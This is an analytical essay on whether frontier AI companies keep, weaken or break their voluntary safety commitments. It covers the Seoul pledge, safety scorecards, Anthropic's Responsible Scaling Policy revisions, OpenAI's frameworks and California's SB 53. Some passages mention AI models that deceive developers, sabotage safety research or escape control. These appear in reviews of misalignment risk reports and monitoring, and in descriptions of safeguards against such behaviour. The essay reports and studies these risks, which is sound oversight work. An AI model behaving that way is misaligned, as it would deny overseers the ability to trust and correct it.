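Checking whether each signer of the Seoul pledge has published a safety framework, which was due by February 2025, takes much less judgement than scoring the rest of the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that tests AI models, names 12 companies that have published one. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Four of the 20 signers had joined after the summit.

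The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter count and found lower compliance. It reported in the month of the deadline that most of the original 16 signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge.

Lack of means explains little of the failure to write a framework, since writing one takes some staff time and Magic, a start-up, did it. But the enforcement view does not obviously predict the failure either, because a company saves so little by breaking this promise. Most of the companies without a framework are outside the leading group, so perhaps fewer customers and journalists were asking them for one.

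Publishing a safety framework may commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent.

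These scores are closer to a measure of depth than of compliance, since a company that never promised to appoint a risk officer breaks no promise by not having one. They measure depth imperfectly, because a company may write down what it already does. Downs and colleagues would expect low scores for promises that nobody enforces, but Stelling and colleagues point out that low scores are also to be expected in a young field.

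A high score can also mislead. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent, but SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework. Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34 percent is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

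### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

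| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | No |
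| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The reviewers also considered matters such as military work and harm to chatbot users, so an F reflects more than whether a company kept its promises. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The most important finding for compliance is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework. A company can rank first on a scorecard of current policies even after withdrawing its most demanding promise.

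The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey also had the lowest scores. This may be because careless companies are less willing to answer, or because reviewers had less to credit. xAI had answered in earlier rounds, and its grade fell when it stopped. But not answering is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because reviewers also criticised xAI for gaps in its safety tests and for sexual images of people, including minors, that its chatbot Grok reportedly produced.

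Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral argued that customers can build their own safety controls into such models. That might excuse some missing safeguards, but it does not excuse Mistral for still not publishing by June 2026 the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

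The institute has a position of its own. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in the press release for the previous edition that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). When asked about that edition's poor grades, he blamed a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025), which is roughly the enforcement view. Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether the company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute lists among its projects.

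Several of the reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry. The grades may still be right, but readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The finding about pause pledges depends less on trust, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### Costly, vague or hard to show?

The lowest White House score, for securing model weights, is consistent with both explanations, because the commitment is both costly and difficult, and companies may be protecting their weights in secret. AI Lab Watch (2025), another scorecard, shows a similar pattern. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 68 percent for boosting safety research and 3 percent for preparing security against the most capable attackers. Google DeepMind scored 56 and 5 percent, and OpenAI 37 and 0 percent. Published research can bring a company prestige and recruits,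 which strict security does not, but outsiders can also see research much more easily.

Vague wording mostly gives scorers more discretion. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting some abuse. Vague wording does not reliably lower scores. The seventh White House commitment is equally vague about "advancing AI safety research" and empowering trust and safety teams, but 12 of the 16 companies got credit for the first and only two for the second.

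Rewards for reporting flaws don't fit either explanation well. A bounty scheme is fairly cheap and clearly defined, and it only works if people hear about it. Yet eight companies scored zero. All were later signers, and they included Apple, IBM and Nvidia, which could easily afford a scheme. Some may have released no model that required a bounty, because the pledge's scope is limited. Others may have neglected a promise that nobody was checking.

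The most informative comparison is within the commitment on public reporting. The companies promised to publish, so a missing document is better evidence of a breach here than under the other commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported the results of safety evaluations. Outsiders can check both kinds of report equally easily, but capability reports help to sell the product, while safety results may put customers off. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among the companies without a safety report, and all three could afford to test a model. This fits a lack of motive better than a lack of means, though safety testing does need specialists, and some companies may again have had no model that the pledge covered.

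### Whether richer companies do better

If money were the main obstacle, the largest companies should lead. They do not:

| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 17% |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 3% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not scored |
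| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not scored |
| Apple | 13% | Not scored | Not scored |

Microsoft's scores range from 3 to 73 percent because the scorers asked different questions and set different standards, so readers need to know both to interpret a score. The companies' rankings vary less than their scores. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had far less money than Apple or Microsoft, are at or near the top in every column.

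The companies that do best specialise in frontier models. On the managerial view, this is because they employ more people who know how to test such models, a capacity that takes time to build even with money. On the enforcement view, it is because governments, customers and their own staff watch them more closely. Specialists also have more models to report on, and so more chances to earn points. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

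Stelling and colleagues offer a way to tell whether companies score poorly because they don't know how to do better or because they are unwilling to. They calculated what a company would score if it matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. Such a company would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. On governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20. On measuring risk and setting limits on it, it would score only 39 percent, compared with a median of 17.

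They suggest the governance gap may be a problem of adoption, because mature practices exist but most companies have not taken them up. Even the best scores on measuring risk are low, which may instead be a problem of innovation, because nobody yet has good methods. The governance gap therefore looks more like a lack of motive, whereas companies may lack the means to measure risk well. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, have had corporate governance departments for years but scored only 25 and 21 percent on governance, though they may do more than their frameworks promise.

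The weakened pause pledges are harder to explain by a lack of means, because companies control their own releases and the four that weakened their pledges are among the most capable in the industry. These four were also among the few that had made detailed pause pledges, so the weakening does not show that they are less reliable than companies that promised less.

If the managerial view is right, frameworks should improve as companies gain experience, and in some respects they have. By April 2026 Google DeepMind's framework covered manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of its models. But Stelling and colleagues found that an earlier revision had loosened several obligations. Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough) as tests and threats changed. Under the revised text, it "may" do so if it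 judges this necessary. The revision also removed a numerical benchmark for how much a model would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold, and it let the company weigh a model's added risk against what competitors had already released. These looser obligations fit the enforcement view better. But some of the original terms may have been badly designed, and Stelling and colleagues note that when a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or weakening its commitments.

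## How AI companies kept, changed or broke particular promises

Outsiders can tell little about why a company revised a promise from the new wording. They can learn more by following one promise over several years and comparing each explanation with what the company did next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the fullest record. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, with notes on what it changed and usually why.

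### Anthropic's promise to halt

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build dangerous models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It described AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, since the models that would need them were several generations away.

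Anthropic later said it had hoped the promise would make staff work on safeguards sooner, because a launch would depend on them, and that rivals would copy the policy. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would give governments and other companies a reason to act. Anthropic recognised that some later safeguards, such as those against state-backed hackers, would probably be beyond any one company, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

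After a year, Anthropic reviewed its conduct and admitted four lapses, including finishing some tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Its tests in one area were not designed to show the promised sixfold safety margin, and its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

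Ambiguity explains the replaced tests fairly well, and lack of means explains the missing margin. Neither explains why Anthropic left out well-known test methods. Haste may explain this, since Anthropic said that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and no outsider had forced it to disclose them.

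### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the promise changed its behaviour. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers. They may have copied Anthropic, or the technique may have been obvious enough that Anthropic would have adopted it without the policy.

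The company describes the costs as reasonable. That fits Guzman's account of reputation, on which a trusted party keeps promises of moderate cost.

Shortly beforehand, in March 2025, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, it would have had to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* justifies the change on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. If the company was already training Claude Opus 4 in March, it arguably changed the rule after the rule had begun to apply, which would make this a broken promise.

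In mid-May, about a week before the launch, Anthropic added the footnote that excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. It argued that people seeking a weapon were more likely to bypass a public model's safeguards than to steal its weights. The argument is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible a year earlier. The approaching launch may have created pressure to lower the standard, or it may have led staff to read it closely for the first time.

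### Three reasons for dropping the halt

Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise to halt, and Anthropic gave three main reasons.

Anthropic had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

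Anthropic also doubted that it could build the safeguards for higher levels alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights, is "currently not possible".

The remaining reason was that governments had acted slowly and turned towards economic growth, and that Anthropic did not want to stop while less careful rivals continued.

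The managerial view attributes non-compliance to ambiguity and lack of means, but neither explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training. The promise applied when Anthropic could not build the required safeguards, and a company needs no special security to stop training. RAND's judgement implies that keeping the promise could have meant a very long halt, which is evidence of what Anthropic would have given up by complying, not of whether it could comply. Unclear thresholds did not prevent a cautious decision either, as Anthropic had shown in May 2025.

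Anthropic points out that ambiguity made it harder to persuade others to join in, and this made it more likely that the company would halt alone. The decisive reason was therefore the disadvantage of stopping in a race, which is central to the enforcement view.

Circumstances had also changed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman as saying the company "misjudged what the environment would look like". But Anthropic had known in 2023 that it might need help from governments. It made a promise that other people's decisions could make harder to keep, and it did not say prominently enough that it might withdraw if that happened.

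GovAI also reports a less flattering reason. Crossing a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a halt, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The dates make this worry more than theoretical. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic ruled, with some doubt, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and Anthropic's duty to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.

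### GovAI and the critics

GovAI's two analysts disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used an exception, but using an exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They had never thought a halt was likely.

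They still wanted Anthropic to promise more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it released very capable models. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

This defence starts from the situation in February 2026, when Anthropic was unlikely to keep its promise. The critics are more concerned with what people had done before then because they believed the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed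 hackers.

Habryka's conversations were private, but Hubinger commented in writing. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company gained goodwill from a promise and should face consequences for withdrawing it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had reportedly always regarded the policy as a weaker sort of commitment. So even people inside the company may have disagreed about how firmly it had bound itself, and clearer thresholds would not have resolved that.

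### How the exceptions for rivals grew

Anthropic's promise contained a competitor clause from the beginning. The company widened the clause in 2024 and reversed the default in 2026. OpenAI added its own competitor clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
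| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | If a rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI (2025) | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm this, announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic 3.0 (2026) | By default, for the strongest safeguards. They become binding only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals are demonstrably careful |

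OpenAI's clause is harder to use quietly than Anthropic's current one, because a rival must act first and OpenAI must make an announcement. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and how much risk OpenAI would add. A company with such a clause can also use bad news about its competitors to justify invoking it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay if the company has a clear lead, or if it has "strong evidence" that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety. The policy requires no delay in a close race where companies know little about each other's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. In an assurance game, a promise to match careful rivals could help to stop a race, but only if the companies can observe one another.

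### Revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic's later revisions moved in both directions, as the main changes listed in its log show:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; an ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers ASL-3 | New threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
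| 2.1, March 2025 | No deadline for defining the next level's tests | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to halt; stronger future security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Public risk reports every three to six months; outside review of some reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research | None, though the text now says that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
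| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff guaranteed a fully unredacted report | Anthropic must disclose every redaction |

(Version 3.3, of May 2026, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the new wording fitted the danger better.)

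Anthropic has made its threshold for AI research harder to cross by revising the definition. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 made clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says, however, that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

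Anthropic declared the threshold met despite the narrower wording. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold for AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, not on current models.

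A company that avoids declarations with serious consequences for itself should make them more readily once the consequences are milder. By November, a declaration no longer risked triggering the halt in Anthropic's old policy. But Anthropic's research had also sped up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. Either the milder consequences or the faster research could explain the declaration.

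### Computing power, a late report and a missed deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team doing this research left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

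OpenAI did not say how it would count the fifth of its computing power, whether the team would get it evenly over the four years, or whether other safety work qualified. These gaps made the promise easier to put off. The four years run until July 2027, so a strict reader might still call the outcome undecided. A shortage of computing power is a poor excuse, because OpenAI had promised a share of what it already had. The same chips could train and run products, so keeping the promise meant giving up more as demand grew.

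Google's lapse was smaller. Despite its White House commitment on public reporting, it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and did not publish a safety report until 16 April. That first report was brief. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge.

Google kept its promise to the White House only if experimental releases don't count, yet members of the public were using the model, and calling it experimental did not change the risks. Google clearly had the resources to write the report, so the most likely causes of the delay are a convenient ambiguity in the promise and a wish not to hold up a launch for paperwork. Google published the report fairly quickly after complaints, which fits the managerial view, though the complaints were also a mild form of enforcement.

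xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a deadline that left no room for interpretation. In February 2025, when its safety framework was due under the Seoul pledge, it published an eight-page draft that covered only future models and promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May, and the finished framework came out on 20 August. In the meantime xAI released a major new model, Grok 4.

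xAI probably gave the framework low priority because a delay had few consequences for the company. A young company may well need more time to hire people who can write such a document, and xAI did eventually finish it, but xAI was also able to raise billions of dollars and build one of the world's largest computing centres in months.

### Promises kept and an unpromised delay

Anthropic has kept several newer promises. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, by 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR staff equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

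Anthropic also met one of the public goals that replaced some of its firmer commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The company had to show that the system matched or beat the combined results of all participants in its bounty scheme, and judged that it had done so in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had set the goal itself, called it ambitious but achievable, and measured the result. The success is a good sign for modest promises, but it is little evidence of whether companies will keep promises that require large sacrifices.

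Anthropic gave up more with the delay it announced on 30 November. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

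Mowshowitz had written in April that an extended and costly pause would prove him wrong about Anthropic. It is debatable whether a six-week pause meets that test. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to ruin the business.

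The delay also weakens a simple version of Anthropic's argument from February, that slowing down unilaterally always makes the world less safe. If that were true, the company should not have delayed. Anthropic apparently thinks that a short delay on its own is acceptable but an open-ended one is not. In February it could have promised a short delay, for instance a fixed number of weeks, whenever safeguards fell behind.

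### What outside reviewers could see

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before its staff began working inside the company. In March 2026 it commented on an unredacted report about the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then on a revised version that Anthropic sent three weeks later (METR 2026). This resembles the exchange of explanations that Chayes and Chayes recommend.

The October review was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted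 that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not inspect its systems.

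Even when evaluators get better access, a company can still limit what they publish. METR saw a great deal of private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument, whereas before they had to trust Anthropic.

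METR is at least a separate party with its own reputation to protect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this is not enough, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The October review answers part of this objection, since friendly reviewers still published an unwelcome verdict. It does not answer the point about authority, because METR could tell the public that the risk report was inadequate but could not delay a model.

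### Dismissals and resignations

Employees know more about a company than visiting reviewers do, but the company also has more power over employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

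The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a reason to say less, and evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look.

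Others resigned. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that public attention to the risks surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

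A resignation is a fairly credible signal, because the person gives up a well-paid job to send it. But people who resign are not a random sample of staff, and a general warning does not show that the company broke any particular promise. Employees who resign also lose their influence inside the company. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many do, the companies may find it harder to recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats recruitment as a strong force, claiming that rivals become much more interested in a responsible practice once a few recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. But the departures would also leave fewer people inside who could notice a breach.

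Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises help only if staff believe the company will keep them even when a report is inconvenient.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Companies have good reasons to give a managerial explanation for breaking or weakening a promise, such as an unclear rule, because it sounds better than saying the breach was profitable. A stated reason is more believable when it embarrasses the company. Anthropic's admission that it left basic methods out of its tests is therefore better evidence than its argument that halting would let less responsible developers take the lead, since that argument also justifies staying in business. But an argument that serves a company's interests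 may still be sincere, and it may be correct.

A company's conduct is a better test of its explanations. A company that blames unclear rules should try to clarify them, and Anthropic has repeatedly reworked its threshold for AI research, though each clarification made the threshold harder to cross. A company that blames its rivals should want laws that bind everyone. In February, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less to bring about such laws than its own reasoning called for. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with required audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a draft bill that leaked from the company in October was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

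Even if a company has acted consistently, its record doesn't show what it would do under conditions that have not arisen. Nobody will know whether competition was Anthropic's real reason for dropping the halt until one of the conditions in its competitor clause holds and a delay is expensive.

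## What changes when law, courts and auditors stand behind a promise

Anthropic dropped its promise to halt less than eight weeks after a California law began requiring the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law did not prevent this because it lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons. American state laws have so far mostly required companies to keep whatever promises they make, which is a weaker rule than requiring them to make particular promises.

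### Frameworks that companies must follow

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

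Nobody has to audit the company, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The attorney general's office depends largely on published documents, employees and outside watchdogs to learn of a breach. The developer also decides what its framework contains. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

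New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own policies promise. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model before release. The public may see only a summary. The office can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw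 the model.

| | Main duty | Who checks | Largest penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework and follow it | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act and safety chapter (EU) | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report to the AI Office | AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

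The American penalties are small for the companies that face them. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose at most 0.2 percent of it for one violation of SB 53. A company with $20 billion would lose at most 0.005 percent, or $1 million, while the maximum European fine would be $600 million.

Whether fines of this size deter a breach depends on how much the promise costs to keep. Suppose a safeguard would delay a launch and cost the company $20 million, and the company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a regulator would prove a breach (both numbers are invented). The penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make the safeguard the cheaper choice. A single California fine is far smaller, though it could easily exceed the cost of filling in a form. SB 53 should therefore work better for duties to publish than for promises to hold a model back, unless a court counts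 many violations or the bad publicity hurts the company more than the fine.

### Signing, refusing and publishing

Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the European code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signers included no Chinese developer.

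A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the act. Meta still has to reduce systemic risks, but it has to show in some other way that it does so. By contrast, a company could avoid the Seoul pledge simply by not signing it. Mistral had still not published its Seoul framework by June 2026, but the code requires it to give one to the AI Office. Mistral's public record doesn't show whether it has done so.

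The clearest change in disclosure is at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53, in addition to its voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the new document, OpenAI promises to rate every new model from one to three on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on harmful manipulation, and on loss of control. Signers of the European code agree to assess the same four risks, so the code probably shaped the document. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Legal duties therefore seem to have led OpenAI to promise more than it had voluntarily.

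### The first alleged breaches of SB 53

Forlini found that OpenAI had assigned none of the promised ratings to the major models it released after May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices line up with specific regulations.

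That answer leaves the missing ratings unexplained. OpenAI has hundreds of safety tests to draw on and could have published four numbers per model at little expense, so it probably didn't lack the means. Each rating determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply, and a company that never assigns a rating never has to show that it applied the matching safeguards. OpenAI did give Astra the highest cyber rating, "critical", under its older framework, so it would be unfair to infer that it was hiding the danger of cyberattacks. The missing ratings matter most for loss of control, where OpenAI gave no other rating in their place.

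An earlier dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

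Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also said that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before a release. Nolan also reports that OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range independence and relied on substitutes.

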